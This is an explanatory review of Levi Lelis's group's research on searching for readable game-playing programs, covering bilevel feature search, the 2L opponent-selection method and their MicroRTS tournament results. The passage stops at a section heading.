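# Levi Lelis's work on guiding the search for game-playing programs: bilevel search and the choice of opponents

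## Game strategies written as programs, and why the search for them stalls

Levi Lelis is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), on leave from the Universidade Federal de Viçosa in Brazil. According to Amii's profile *Levi Lelis*, his group works on algorithms that produce knowledge, such as game strategies, in a form people can interpret and learn from.

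Part of this work concerns programmatic strategies, which are game-playing programs that a person can read. An automatic search finds them by trying one candidate after another and keeping the better ones. The search gets little information beyond who wins, and early candidates mostly lose. In 2023 the group published two ways to address this. Aleixo and Lelis added a second search, over features of the game such as the number of units a player trains, in *Show Me the Way!* Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues changed the opponents each candidate plays in *Choosing Well Your Opponents*.

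The case for writing strategies as programs is that people can read, check and modify them. A neural network or a tree search may play better, but its decisions are hard to follow. Mariño, Moraes and colleagues, in *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2021), point out that commercial game studios rely on scripts because designers can understand and predict them, and so trust them in production. But scripts are slow to write by hand, and a script for one map may do badly on a map that a player has just made. Moraes and his co-authors likewise suggest that experts in the games industry would value being able to read and modify a machine-made strategy. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) notes that one can choose a language whose programs are easier to understand and verify, but it presents the readability of existing examples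 as an intuition, not a measurement. The two 2023 papers don't measure readability either, since their experiments test how well the programs play.

### A toy language and random changes to its programs

The search needs a space of programs to look through. A domain-specific language, a small programming language for one task, supplies it, and the language's grammar fixes which programs are possible. Both 2023 papers use the same toy grammar as an illustration:

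```
I → C  |  if (B) then C
C → c1 |  c2
B → b1 |  b2
```

The arrow means "replace with" and the bar means "or". I, C and B are placeholders (non-terminals). The lower-case symbols are finished pieces of program. The commands are c1 and c2, and the conditions, which are true or false in a given state of the game, are b1 and b2. Starting from I and replacing placeholders until none remain gives six programs: c1, c2, and the four combinations of a condition with a command. A realistic language adds loops and sequences of commands, which make the number of possible programs unlimited.

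In memory a program is a syntax tree, which records the replacements that produced it. The tree for "if b1 then c1" looks like this:

```
          I
   ┌────┬─┴──┬────┐
   if   B   then  C
        │         │
        b1        c1
```

Local search starts from one such tree and picks one of its placeholder nodes, each with equal probability. It replaces everything below that node with a new random subtree generated from the grammar. If it picks C, the new program may be "if b1 then c2". If it picks B, the condition may become b2. If it picks I, it replaces the whole program. The search then plays matches with the changed program to decide whether to keep it.

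The rule for keeping a change differs between the papers. Moraes and colleagues use hill climbing, which moves to the new program only if it scores strictly higher. Aleixo and Lelis use simulated annealing, which always accepts an equal or better program and sometimes accepts a worse one. If Ψ is the score, p the current program and p′ the changed one, the probability of acceptance is

```
min( 1, exp( β · (Ψ(p′) − Ψ(p)) / T ) )
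```

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on, from a starting value of 100, as 100 / (1 + 0.9j) at step j. With their setting of β = 200, a change that costs half a point has about a 15% chance of acceptance at the first step and about one chance in 22,000 at the tenth. The run ends after roughly 110 steps, when T drops below 1, so for most of its length the method hardly ever accepts a worse program.

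### What the search is looking for

The games in question have two players and are zero-sum: what one gains the other loses. Write U(p, q) for the result when program p plays program q, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The goal is to solve

```
max over p   min over q   U(p, q)
```

with both p and q ranging over all the programs in the language. In words, find the program whose worst result, against whatever opponent suits it least, is as good as possible. A pair of programs that are each the best reply to the other is a Nash equilibrium within the language. Aleixo and Lelis assume that such a pair exists without any random mixing of strategies. The restriction to the language matters, since a program that no other program in it can beat may still lose to a neural network, or to a human-written program that uses instructions the language lacks.

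No one can check every p against every q, so the papers break the problem into smaller ones. A best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it. In practice, the term means the best program that the local search finds before its time runs out. Self-play repeats this search, each time against opponents from earlier in the same run. Iterated best response (IBR) starts with an arbitrary program and repeatedly searches for a best response to the latest program alone. Fictitious play (FP) keeps every earlier opponent and trains each new program against all of them, equally weighted. Scoring a candidate against ten opponents takes ten times as many matches as scoring it against one, so FP needs more computation than IBR. But IBR can produce programs that lose to earlier opponents, and it can cycle through the same strategies.

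Neural networks also learn through self-play, but they can use a gradient to adjust each weight slightly. Programs have no gradient, and changing one condition may have no effect or may ruin the strategy. Local search has only the changed program's score to guide it.

### MicroRTS and its competition

Most of the evidence comes from MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research. Two players share a grid map. Workers collect resources, construct buildings and can fight. A base stores resources and trains workers, and a barracks trains light, heavy and ranged combat units, which differ in the damage they can take, the damage they inflict and their attack range. A player has 100 milliseconds to decide on each move and wins by removing all the other side's units. The maps differ enough to call for different strategies. Aleixo and Lelis used three, of 24×24, 32×32 and 64×64 squares, and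 treated them as similar but separate games.

MicroRTS has had a regular competition since 2017. Its organisers say on the page MicroRTS AI competition that they set it up to study the research questions of real-time strategy games without the heavy engineering that StarCraft requires. Every entry plays every other, with 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. The papers measure strength in the same way, using a winning rate calculated as wins plus half of draws, divided by matches played.

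COAC (also spelled CoacAI) won in 2020 and Mayari in 2021. Human programmers wrote both, which makes them a natural benchmark for machine-written programs, and they were the latest winners when Lelis and his co-authors ran their 2023 experiments. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, a set of seven neural networks that won in 2023 after 70 GPU-days of training. On the smaller maps it won about 90% of its games against each of the two earlier champions, but its general-purpose networks for larger maps never beat either. TMA won in 2024, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026). A program that beats COAC and Mayari is therefore better than strong human-written scripts, but not necessarily better than every other MicroRTS agent.

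### Two earlier systems

Lelis and his collaborators had already built two systems of this kind, and each eased the search by bringing in information from another player.

Mariño and colleagues combined IBR and local search with a way of shrinking the language. Their system first records a match in which A3N, a tree-search program, plays against itself. It then repeatedly selects the command that reproduces the most remaining actions in the record, until the selected commands reproduce every action. It drops the other commands, along with any condition that was always true or always false during the match. This leaves far fewer programs to search. In each of 400 rounds, the search makes 70 mutated copies of the current program and 20 new random programs, plays each against the current program twice, and adopts the best one if it beats the current program.

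For comparison, the group had four professional programmers write scripts in the same language for four maps. Across the maps, the system's scripts won an average of 68.6% of the time against all the scripts and search algorithms in the comparison, while scripts from the same search without the simplified language won 54.7%. The best programmer's scripts won 79.8%, and the other three programmers finished below the system. The system came first on two maps but won only 39.4% of the time on a third, where a wall of resources separates the players. Its script for that map used almost all its resources on barracks and trained so many workers that they got in each other's way around the base. The programmers took a little over an hour on average to write all four scripts, whereas the system's script for each map was the best from ten runs, each of which took between half an hour and seven hours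 on a 56-core machine.

One of the winning scripts shows how readable such a program can be, and where reading it stops helping. In plain words it runs:

```
for each unit u:
    if an enemy is within 5 squares of u:  attack the closest one
    otherwise:                             harvest resources
    train a worker
    harvest resources
```

When the researchers deleted the script's last line, its win rate against one of the human-written scripts fell from 50% to zero. Someone reading the program would probably think the line useless, because every unit already has an order by then. But the game's pathfinding sometimes fails when another unit blocks the way, and the extra order gets the idle unit moving and clears the jam.

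The second system, described in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* (Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis, 2022), takes more from the other player. It imitates that player to learn a sketch, an unfinished program that the search then completes. In MicroRTS, the system scores a candidate by its wins and breaks ties in favor of the candidate whose match is more similar to the imitated player's. If the imitated player trained ten ranged units and the candidate trained four, the similarity for ranged units is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The system averages this figure over all unit types and the resources collected. At the start, every candidate loses, so similarity alone guides the search until some candidates win.

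The imitated player does not have to be strong. A3N never beat COAC on the maps in the study, yet a search that began by imitating A3N found programs with winning rates near 100% against COAC. The same search without imitation never beat COAC on the two largest maps. Even a weak player's matches include useful steps, such as building a barracks and training units from it. Comparing totals also worked better than comparing actions one by one, because an action such as building a barracks may happen only once in a match and so barely affects a count of matching moves. All these programs were trained and tested against COAC, so the result does not show how they would do against other opponents.

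Copying a strong player outright can fail because the language may contain no program that behaves as the player does. Aleixo and Lelis, following Qiu and Zhu's 2022 work, call this the representation gap. A3N, for instance, can move a single unit one square to the right, but the MicroRTS language has no command that precise. The closest copy in the language may then be a poor strategy, even if the original is excellent. A sketch largely avoids this problem because the search goes on to rewrite it to try to win. But learning a sketch still requires someone's matches to learn from, and for a new game there may be none.

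### Two faults in the signal

Without another player to imitate, the search is back to wins and losses. Suppose the current opponent sends a steady stream of light units, and consider three programs:

```
A:  harvest with one worker; attack with the rest
B:  harvest with one worker; build a barracks; attack with the rest
C:  harvest with one worker; build a barracks; train ranged units;
    attack with the rest
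```

Suppose C wins and A and B lose. B is one step from winning and A is two, but both score zero. Hill climbing that starts from A and generates B will reject B because its score is no higher. To make progress, it must by chance add both the barracks and the ranged units in a single change. Simulated annealing will accept B, but it will just as readily accept any other losing program or go back to A. Aleixo and Lelis describe the landscape that such a score produces as one with large plateaus, flat regions where no direction looks better than another.

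The search stalls partly because the score is too coarse. Two matches, one from each starting position, can give only five different averages, and the result of a match leaves out everything that happened before the end. Aleixo and Lelis's algorithm, Bilevel Synthesis (Bi-S), addresses this by using what a program did during the match as well as the result.

The other part of the problem is the choice of opponent. With IBR, a candidate that loses to the latest opponent but beats all the earlier ones scores the same as a candidate that beats nobody. Moraes and colleagues attribute the weak signal to using a single opponent, and their algorithm, Local Learner (2L), selects which earlier opponents to keep. The two repairs overlap a little, because more opponents also mean more possible scores. But if A and B lose to every opponent in the set, they still tie, however large the set is, whereas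 counting barracks distinguishes them after one match. Counting barracks doesn't show how B would do against an opponent it has never met, though.

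## Early 2023: searching for target features as well as programs

In *Show Me the Way! Bilevel Search for Synthesizing Programmatic Strategies*, Aleixo and Lelis describe each match by seven numbers, which they call features: how many worker, light, heavy and ranged units the program trained, how many bases and barracks it built, and how many resources it collected.

Their algorithm, Bi-S, runs two searches together. A feature search looks for a target, which is a set of values for the seven numbers that tends to go with winning. A program search looks for a program that beats the current opponent, and uses the target to choose between programs that do equally well. The rest of self-play stays the same. IBR or FP picks the opponent and calls Bi-S, which returns the best response it has found.

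### One call to Bi-S

In plain words, the algorithm runs:

```
repeat until time runs out:
    1. the feature search picks a target V, one value per feature
    2. take from the library the program whose features are closest to V
    3. improve that program by simulated annealing against the opponent
    4. record the features and the score of every program tried in step 3
    5. add all those programs to the library
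return the program with the highest score
```

The distance in step 2 is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding features. A difference of ten resources therefore counts the same as a difference of ten barracks, although building ten barracks would be a much more unusual way to play.

The library starts empty, so the first local search begins from a random program. The library then persists through all later calls with new opponents. Medeiros and colleagues restarted annealing each time from the program that the previous round had returned, whereas Bi-S can start from any program it has already tried. If programs with many ranged units have been winning, the search can return to one of them, even if it abandoned that program hours earlier.

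However, features stored from a match against an earlier opponent are only a rough guide to what the program will do against the current one. The same program may train twenty units against a passive opponent and two against one that attacks immediately.

Step 4 records each program's result under the features the program produced, even if they differ from the target. If the target had six ranged units and a program won with two, the win counts in favor of two. Losses are recorded too, so a round of annealing adds results from roughly 110 programs to the statistics, not just from the one it returns. In *Aprendendo estratégias programáticas através de características comportamentais*, a master's thesis that covers the same algorithm, Aleixo (2023) describes this step in the text as an update to the target's own values, but the thesis's pseudocode agrees with the paper's.

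### How the target settles a tie

Simulated annealing compares game scores first. If the changed program p′ and the current program p score differently, the target has no influence: a program that wins with workers alone replaces a losing program that matches the target exactly. Only when the scores are equal does the algorithm compare the programs' features F with the target V, using

```
similarity(p, V)  =  sum over features j of   1 − |V[j] − F(p)[j]| / max(V[j], F(p)[j])
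```

Each feature adds between 0 and 1, so seven features give a total between 0 and 7. The formula comes from the sketch method, but Aleixo and Lelis take the sum where Medeiros and colleagues took the average. In the thesis, Aleixo describes the program search as the sketch method, except that the target comes from the feature search instead of from the matches of an imitated player.

Take a simplified case with three features: workers trained, ranged units trained and resources collected. Both programs below lose.

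```
target V = (4, 6, 20)

program X:  (4, 0, 10)    1 + 0   + 0.5   =  1.5
program Y:  (4, 3, 15)    1 + 0.5 + 0.75  =  2.25
```

Annealing always accepts a move from X to Y, because Y is closer to the target. The chance of accepting the move back follows from the usual acceptance rule, again with β = 200 but with similarity in the place of the score:

```
T = 100:   exp( 200 · (1.5 − 2.25) / 100 )  =  exp(−1.5)  ≈  0.22
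T = 10:    exp( 200 · (1.5 − 2.25) / 10 )   =  exp(−15)   ≈  0.0000003
```

The temperature falls quickly, to about 53 at the first step of the schedule, where the chance of accepting the step back is 6%, and to 10 at the tenth. Using the sum also makes the search stricter than using the average. Averaged over the three features, the same step back would lower the score by 0.25 and have a 61% chance of being accepted at temperature 100.

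Suppose two losing programs differ only in that one builds a barracks. The search ranks that program higher if the target includes a barracks and lower if it doesn't, so the usefulness of this tie-break depends on the quality of the targets.

Aleixo's thesis has some evidence that matching another player's features helps to find a starting point, but that the search should then put the game score first. The evidence comes from Can't Stop, a dice game in which players must decide when to stop rolling and bank their progress. Aleixo used the sketch method to imitate three players, measuring similarity by final positions on the board, and tested the resulting programs against a strong existing one. They won between 21% and 37% of their games with imitation alone, and between 52% and 56% after a further search for wins. When the imitated player chose its moves at random, the programs became less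 similar to it during the further search while their winning rate rose.

### Choosing the target

If each of the seven features could take ten values, there would be ten million possible targets, far more than a run has time to try. Aleixo and Lelis treat choosing a target as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. In Bi-S, each machine is a complete target, and its payout is the score of the programs found with it.

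The method for choosing, Naïve Sampling, comes from Ontañón's *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017), which used it to pick moves in MicroRTS. Players in MicroRTS give orders to all their units at once, and in one position with nine units on each side, one player had 1,008,288 possible combinations of orders. Naïve Sampling performed about as well as competing methods when there were few combinations and better as the number grew. Aleixo and Lelis used the method with features in place of units.

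The "naïve" part is an assumption that the value of a combination is roughly the sum of the values of its parts:

```
μ(V)  ≈  μ′(v1) + μ′(v2) + … + μ′(v7)
```

Here μ(V) is the average score for the whole target, and μ′(v) is the average score for one value of one feature, such as "six ranged units". The assumption splits one enormous bandit problem into eight smaller ones. Seven local bandits each choose the value of one feature, and a global bandit chooses among the complete targets tried so far. In each round the algorithm either explores by building a new target from the seven local choices or exploits by returning to a target in the global list.

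All these choices follow a rule called ε-greedy, which picks at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the option with the best average. The two-phase version changes the probabilities partway through. In the experiments, each phase lasted one day:

| Probability of | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| building a new target | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| choosing a feature's value at random in a new target | 0.7 | 0.3 |
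| choosing at random when reusing a target | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the first day, seven targets in ten are new, and on average about five of the seven values in a new target are random. On the second day, the algorithm mostly returns to targets that have done well. It also multiplies every μ′ by 0.95 after each choice, so a result loses half its weight after about 14 choices. Older results count for less because the opponent changes during self-play, and an army that beat an earlier opponent may lose to the current one.

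The additive assumption is false in MicroRTS. An early attack with many workers and no barracks may win, and so may an army of ranged units from one barracks. "No barracks" and "six ranged units" could then both have good averages, so their sum would be high for a target that combines them, which no program can reach if it starts without a barracks. The global bandit limits this error because it keeps the averages of whole targets. Ontañón also points out that if each value has some chance of selection, every combination does too, so the sampling can correct a misleading estimate given enough time. With millions of combinations, that may take much longer than two days.

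Until some program draws or wins, every target has the same average, so the feature search has no basis for choosing between them. Bi-S still behaves differently from plain annealing at this stage, because it pushes the programs toward one set of features after another, while plain annealing would wander among losing programs. The sketch method has a sensible target from the first match, but it needs a player to imitate.

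### The learning curves

Aleixo and Lelis compared Bi-S with plain simulated annealing, using each to find best responses for both IBR and FP, which made four systems. Each system ran ten times on each of the three maps, for two days on a single 2.4 GHz processor with 8 GB of memory.

Every two hours, the current programs of the four systems played one another. Both versions with Bi-S did better than the matching versions with plain annealing. The four winning rates always average one half, so they show which system is ahead but not whether all of them are improving. To measure improvement, the researchers also played the programs against a fixed group of outside agents, including COAC, Mayari and several tree-search programs. All four systems improved over time, and Bi-S again did better than plain annealing with either form of self-play.

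Aleixo and Lelis then tested a variant, Bi-S+, that begins with a library from a different map. They used the library from the 24×24 map on the two larger maps, and the one from the 32×32 map on the 24×24 map. With FP, the inherited library led to strong programs sooner, and the results varied less from run to run. With IBR, it made no noticeable difference. They suspect that IBR's single opponent limited the gains, because a better search more reliably finds a program that beats the latest opponent, but that program need not be stronger in general. Moraes and colleagues worked on the choice of opponents later the same year.

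The curves for Bi-S without an inherited library are the clearest evidence for the method, because both methods had the same time, language and form of self-play. But Bi-S adds learned targets, a tie-break and a library that lets the search jump between distant programs, and the experiments don't test these separately. A version with random targets would have shown how much the bandit contributes beyond varying the targets.

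### The tournament

Aleixo and Lelis give most prominence to a simulated tournament in which each of 24 agents played every other on the three maps. The table shows the winning rates of the top ten agents and of the best and worst tree-search programs, PGS and A3N. "Sketch" means the sketch method, with the imitated player in brackets.

| Agent | Total | 24×24 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
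| IBR with Bi-S+ | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| FP with Bi-S+ | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| IBR with sketch (COAC) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| FP with sketch (COAC) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| COAC | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| IBR with sketch (Mayari) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| FP with sketch (Mayari) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Mayari | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| FP with plain annealing | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
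| IBR with plain annealing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| PGS | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| A3N | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The top entry's lead does not depend on its results against weak agents, which can inflate an average over so many opponents. Eleven of the 24 agents won less than half the time, but even with a perfect record against those eleven, the top entry must have averaged about 0.79 against the other twelve to reach 0.89 overall.

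The comparison with COAC and Mayari favors Bi-S+. Those two had to handle several maps in their competition, while each Bi-S+ entry came from a search on the map where it played. According to the paper, Aleixo and Lelis also used a separate program for each starting position. Plain annealing had the same advantage, so that advantage does not explain why Bi-S+ beat it by about 0.24.

Transfer might explain part of the Bi-S entries' lead. Both were Bi-S+, which inherited the results of a two-day run on another map, while plain annealing started from nothing. The gap between 0.89 and 0.65 therefore combines the effects of the features and the extra search. For IBR, the learning curves suggest that the inherited library mattered little, so most of that entry's lead probably comes from Bi-S itself. For FP, the library clearly helped, and the two effects can't be separated using the tournament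 results.

The sketch entries use the same kind of tie-break, but with a fixed target taken from COAC's or Mayari's matches and no library from another map. They beat plain annealing by 0.10 to 0.16, so comparing features helps even without transfer, at least when the target comes from a strong player. Bi-S+ did better than the sketch entries without imitating another player.

With Bi-S+, FP did better than IBR in the learning curves, but the two finished almost level in the tournament. Aleixo and Lelis attribute this to how they chose the tournament entries. The learning curves used each system's most recent program. For the tournament, they took each system's last 20 best responses, had them play one another, and entered the winner for each starting position. IBR can end on a program that beats its predecessor but loses to many others. Playing 20 programs against one another filters out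 such programs after training, roughly as FP does during training.

The other entries fit this explanation. IBR and FP also finished within 0.02 of each other with plain annealing and with both kinds of sketch. The scope of the tournament is less certain, because the thesis reports the same results but describes the 20 programs as coming from all the test runs and has one program play from both starting positions. Choosing programs from ten runs would filter them more strongly than choosing from one.

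### Who supplies the features

Aleixo and Lelis acknowledge as a limitation that a person has to supply the features. The choice was fairly easy for MicroRTS, because the game consists largely of collecting resources and turning them into units, and Medeiros and colleagues had already found that counts of resources and units work. In another game, it may be much harder to say what a losing program should be getting closer to. Even in MicroRTS, totals don't distinguish a barracks built early from one built just before defeat, or ten units attacking together from ten attacking one at a time.

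As a remedy, the two researchers propose writing the game in a formal language such as the Game Description Language, which states a game's rules in logic. A system could then reason about the rules and look for useful features on its own. They describe this as another layer of search on top of the existing two, and leave it to future work. This layer would probably take a lot of computation, since the natural way to judge a set of features is to run Bi-S with it and see how well the resulting programs play.

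## Mid-2023: choosing which opponents a program must face

The 2L algorithm of Moraes and colleagues keeps an earlier opponent if it beats candidates that no other opponent in the set beats. Unlike Bi-S, 2L needs no game features.

### A growing table of strategies

2L is a form of Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a general scheme for self-play that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed at DeepMind for neural networks. PSRO keeps a table with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. Each cell holds the result when those two strategies meet. The table covers a tiny part of the full game, and it grows as follows:

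```
start with one strategy for each player and record the result
repeat until the budget runs out, for each player in turn:
    1. give every strategy of the other player in the table a weight
    2. search for a best response to that weighted mixture
    3. add the best response to the table
    4. play the matches needed to fill in the new cells
```

In the original, step 2 trains a neural network. Moraes and colleagues replace the training with hill climbing, which starts from the player's most recent program, and call the result programmatic PSRO. With this change, large mixtures require more computation. A network in training plays one opponent per game, drawn at random according to the weights, so a game takes the same amount of computation however many opponents there are. Hill climbing compares the scores of whole programs, and plays each candidate against every opponent with a non-zero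 weight.

Older forms of self-play differ only in step 1:

| Method | Weights on the opponents, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Iterated best response (IBR) | 0, 0, …, 0, 1 |
| Fictitious play (FP) | 1/n, 1/n, …, 1/n |
| Double oracle (DO) | the equilibrium mixture for the current table |

DO, an algorithm from 2003, treats the table as a complete game and solves it. It weights the opponents so that the other side's best strategy in the table scores as low as possible. Opponents that don't contribute to this get a weight of zero. Lanctot and colleagues note that DO always reaches an equilibrium of the full game in two-player games, but may have to add every strategy to the table first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium uses all three moves.

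### What each weighting misses

To compare the methods, Moraes and colleagues invented a game called Poachers and Rangers. Rangers choose which gates of a national park to defend, and at the same time poachers choose which to attack. The rangers score +1 if they have defended every gate under attack and −1 otherwise. The best program for the rangers defends every gate. But the language has no loops, so the program needs a separate instruction for each gate, and the search, which isn't given this strategy, has to discover all of them.

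With two gates, IBR can go round in a circle:

```
rangers:    defend[2]
poachers:   attack[1]
rangers:    defend[1]
poachers:   attack[2]
rangers:    defend[2]
```

The rangers could have escaped by answering attack[1] with defend[1,2]. But against attack[1] alone, the longer program scores no higher than defend[1], and a random search is more likely to find the shorter one. FP keeps both attack[1] and attack[2] as opponents. Against an equal mixture of the two, defend[1] averages 0 and defend[1,2] averages +1, so the score favors the program that covers both gates.

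DO's difficulty shows up with five gates. Suppose the table has reached this state, with results from the rangers' side:

| | attack[1] | attack[1,2,3] | attack[1,2,5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| defend[2] | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| defend[1,2,4] | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| defend[1,2,3] | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **DO's weight** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since attack[1,2,5] beats every ranger program so far, the equilibrium puts all the weight on it. The next search can then succeed with defend[1,2,5], and the score doesn't reward defending gate 3, although the table contains an attack on it. DO can recover, because once defend[1,2,5] is in the table, the new equilibrium divides the weight equally between attack[1,2,3] and attack[1,2,5]. But by then DO has used a whole search to relearn information that was already in the table.

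Lanctot and colleagues had seen a similar risk with neural networks, where responses to equilibrium mixtures may do badly in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They addressed it by giving every opponent at least a small weight. With hill climbing, each candidate would then have to play every opponent again, which is what makes FP slow.

### How 2L decides whom to keep

2L starts with every opponent in the mixture and removes those that turn out to be unnecessary. It gets the information from the search itself, which plays hundreds of candidates against the current opponents anyway. One round, for one of the two players, runs:

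```
1. search for a best response to the mixture, all opponents weighted equally
2. during the search, record which candidates each opponent beats
3. play the new program against every opponent in the table;
   if one outside the mixture beats it, restore that opponent
   and repeat the search
4. add the new program to the mixture that the other player will face
5. find a small set of opponents that together beat every candidate
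   that at least one opponent beat in step 2
6. drop the other opponents and weight the remaining ones equally
```

Then the players swap roles. Moraes and colleagues call the opponents in the smallest such set "helpful" and the rest "redundant". A redundant opponent leaves the mixture but stays in the table.

For an example, take a park with more than two gates. The poachers start with attack[2], the rangers answer with defend[2], and the poachers reply with attack[1]. 2L puts both attacks in the mixture, just as FP would, and the rangers' search finds defend[1,2]. The poachers must now beat defend[2] and defend[1,2]. Suppose their search tries attack[1] and attack[2] before it finds attack[3], which beats both defenses. The record of the failed candidates is:

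| Opponent | Beats attack[1] | Beats attack[2] |
|---|---|---|
| defend[2] | no | yes |
| defend[1,2] | yes | yes |

By itself, defend[1,2] beats both candidates, so 2L drops defend[2]. From then on, each new attack costs one match fewer to score.

Finding the smallest set of this kind is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. 2L uses a greedy shortcut. It repeatedly picks the opponent that beats the most remaining candidates and crosses those candidates off, until none are left. If the mixture above also contained defend[3] and the search had tried attack[3], the shortcut would pick defend[1,2] for the first two candidates and defend[3] for the last one, and would still drop defend[2].

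In the five-gate example, 2L can keep the opponent that DO leaves out. Of the three attacks, only attack[1,2,5] beats defend[1,2,3], and only attack[1,2,3] beats defend[1,2,5]. If the rangers' search tries both defenses, both attacks stay in the mixture, and the next program has to defend gates 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Moraes and colleagues say that defend[2] adds no new information once defend[1,2] is present. That is true of which candidates lose to at least one defense, but not of how the candidates rank. With both defenses in the mixture, attack[1] beats one of them and averages 0, while attack[2] loses to both and averages −1. After 2L drops defend[2], the two attacks tie at −1. The tie doesn't matter here, because the poachers need to try a third gate, and attack[1] is no closer to that than attack[2]. In a game where beating a weak opponent is a step toward beating a strong one, 2L could remove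 the partial credit that hill climbing needs.

A more immediate danger is that the search may not try the candidate that would have shown an opponent's value. If the rangers' programs are defend[1] and defend[2], and the poachers' search never tries an attack on gate 1, 2L will drop defend[1] by mistake. Step 3 is meant to correct this. When a later search returns attack[1], 2L plays it against the whole table, finds that defend[1] beats it, puts defend[1] back and searches again. 2L therefore still uses old opponents, though less than FP does, because it plays them only once per new program unless one of them wins.

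The repeated searches can take a lot of computation. IBR, FP and DO run one search per round, while in the worst case 2L runs one for every opponent in the table, restoring one opponent each time. Moraes and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments the check still reduced the total number of games needed, and all their published results use it.

Proving that a program is a best response is impractical in MicroRTS, so 2L treats any program that wins as one. It returns the last program added for each player. This is suitable if the game has a pure dominant strategy, a single program that does at least as well as any other against every opponent. Moraes and colleagues assume that their games have one. The dominant strategy is easy to see in Poachers and Rangers, but nobody has shown that MicroRTS has one. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every pure strategy loses to another, so the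 last program would be a poor answer however well 2L had chosen the opponents. 2L could return a mixture of programs instead, but Moraes and colleagues don't test this in their experiments.

### Two toy games with opposite needs

The experiments measure how much computation a method needs by the number of games it plays, because playing games takes up most of the computation. In Poachers and Rangers, averaged over 10,000 runs, 2L learned to protect more gates than the other methods with far fewer games. FP came second. It accounts for every earlier attack but keeps playing opponents that no longer matter. IBR did worst, probably because it kept cycling through the same strategies, as in the two-gate example.

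In the other toy game, Climbing Monkey, two monkeys climb a tree one branch at a time, and the one that gets higher wins. The program has to list the branches in order, and skipping one ends the climb. A monkey that climbs higher than the best opponent so far also beats all the earlier ones, so the latest opponent is the only one worth playing. Over 300 runs, IBR, DO and 2L did equally well because all three ended up using only that opponent. FP did worst because it also played all the earlier ones.

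The two games support the main claim for 2L, that it can determine how many opponents a game requires. IBR was worst in one game, where FP was second, and joint best in the other, where FP was last. 2L was best or joint best in both. But both games seem unusually well suited to the covering rule. In Poachers and Rangers, a program beats every opponent that a program defending only some of its gates would beat, so it is clear when an opponent has become redundant. Opponents in MicroRTS can rarely be ordered this clearly.

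### The MicroRTS results

In MicroRTS, Moraes and colleagues used seven maps, from 8×8 to 32×32 squares, and ran each method 40 times. They show learning curves for four maps they describe as representative. 2L was never worse than the other methods on these maps and was often far better. DO did well on most of them but fell well behind 2L and FP on one of the 32×32 maps, and IBR did poorly on all four.

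The conference paper and the preprint describe the curves differently. In the conference paper, Moraes and colleagues have the four methods' programs play one another after equal numbers of games, so the curves show only which method is ahead. In the preprint, each program plays the other methods' final programs, so a rising curve means that the program is getting stronger. 2L is ahead under both descriptions.

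The researchers then held a simulated tournament with COAC, Mayari and two older human-written scripts, WorkerRush and LightRush. Each method ran eight times, its eight programs played one another, and the winner entered the tournament. Entrants met ten times on each map, five from each starting position, and the whole procedure ran five times. The table shows average winning rates with their standard deviations:

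| Entrant | Total | 2L's rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2L | 0.72 ± 0.13 | – |
| DO | 0.67 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.30 |
| FP | 0.63 ± 0.13 | 0.59 ± 0.34 |
| Mayari | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.66 ± 0.19 |
| IBR | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.24 |
| COAC | 0.43 ± 0.26 | 0.76 ± 0.22 |
| WorkerRush | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |
| LightRush | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.87 ± 0.11 |

2L was the only entrant to average more than half against every other. DO did so against all the others except 2L. The choice of opponents matters, since all four methods used the same language and the same hill climbing, and IBR finished at least 0.17 behind the other three.

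It is much less clear that 2L is better than DO and FP. In direct play, 2L scored 0.07 above even against DO and 0.09 above even against FP, which is small compared with the spreads of 0.30 and 0.34. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between maps, since COAC's rate against WorkerRush has a spread of 0.36 even though neither program changes between tournaments. But even if all 35 combinations of map and tournament count as independent results, 2L's lead is about 1.4 standard errors over DO and 1.6 over FP, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The learning curves are better evidence for 2L because they average 40 runs of each method.

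Moraes and colleagues report a significance test only for the comparison of 2L with the human-written winners, COAC and Mayari. It gives a probability below 0.00001 that chance alone would produce such large differences between 2L's total and theirs. The gap to COAC is wide, but the gap to Mayari is only 0.10. Given the spreads in the table, a gap that small would yield such a low probability only if the test treated roughly ninety results per entrant as independent. Repeated matches between the same programs on the same map are not independent, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the lead over Mayari.

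The tournament also doesn't reliably show what one run of 2L will produce, because it used the best of eight runs. All four methods were selected this way, but the selection most helps methods whose results vary widely from run to run, since they need only one lucky run. Producing a program of tournament strength would require all eight runs and the matches between them.

### 2L outside its own tournament

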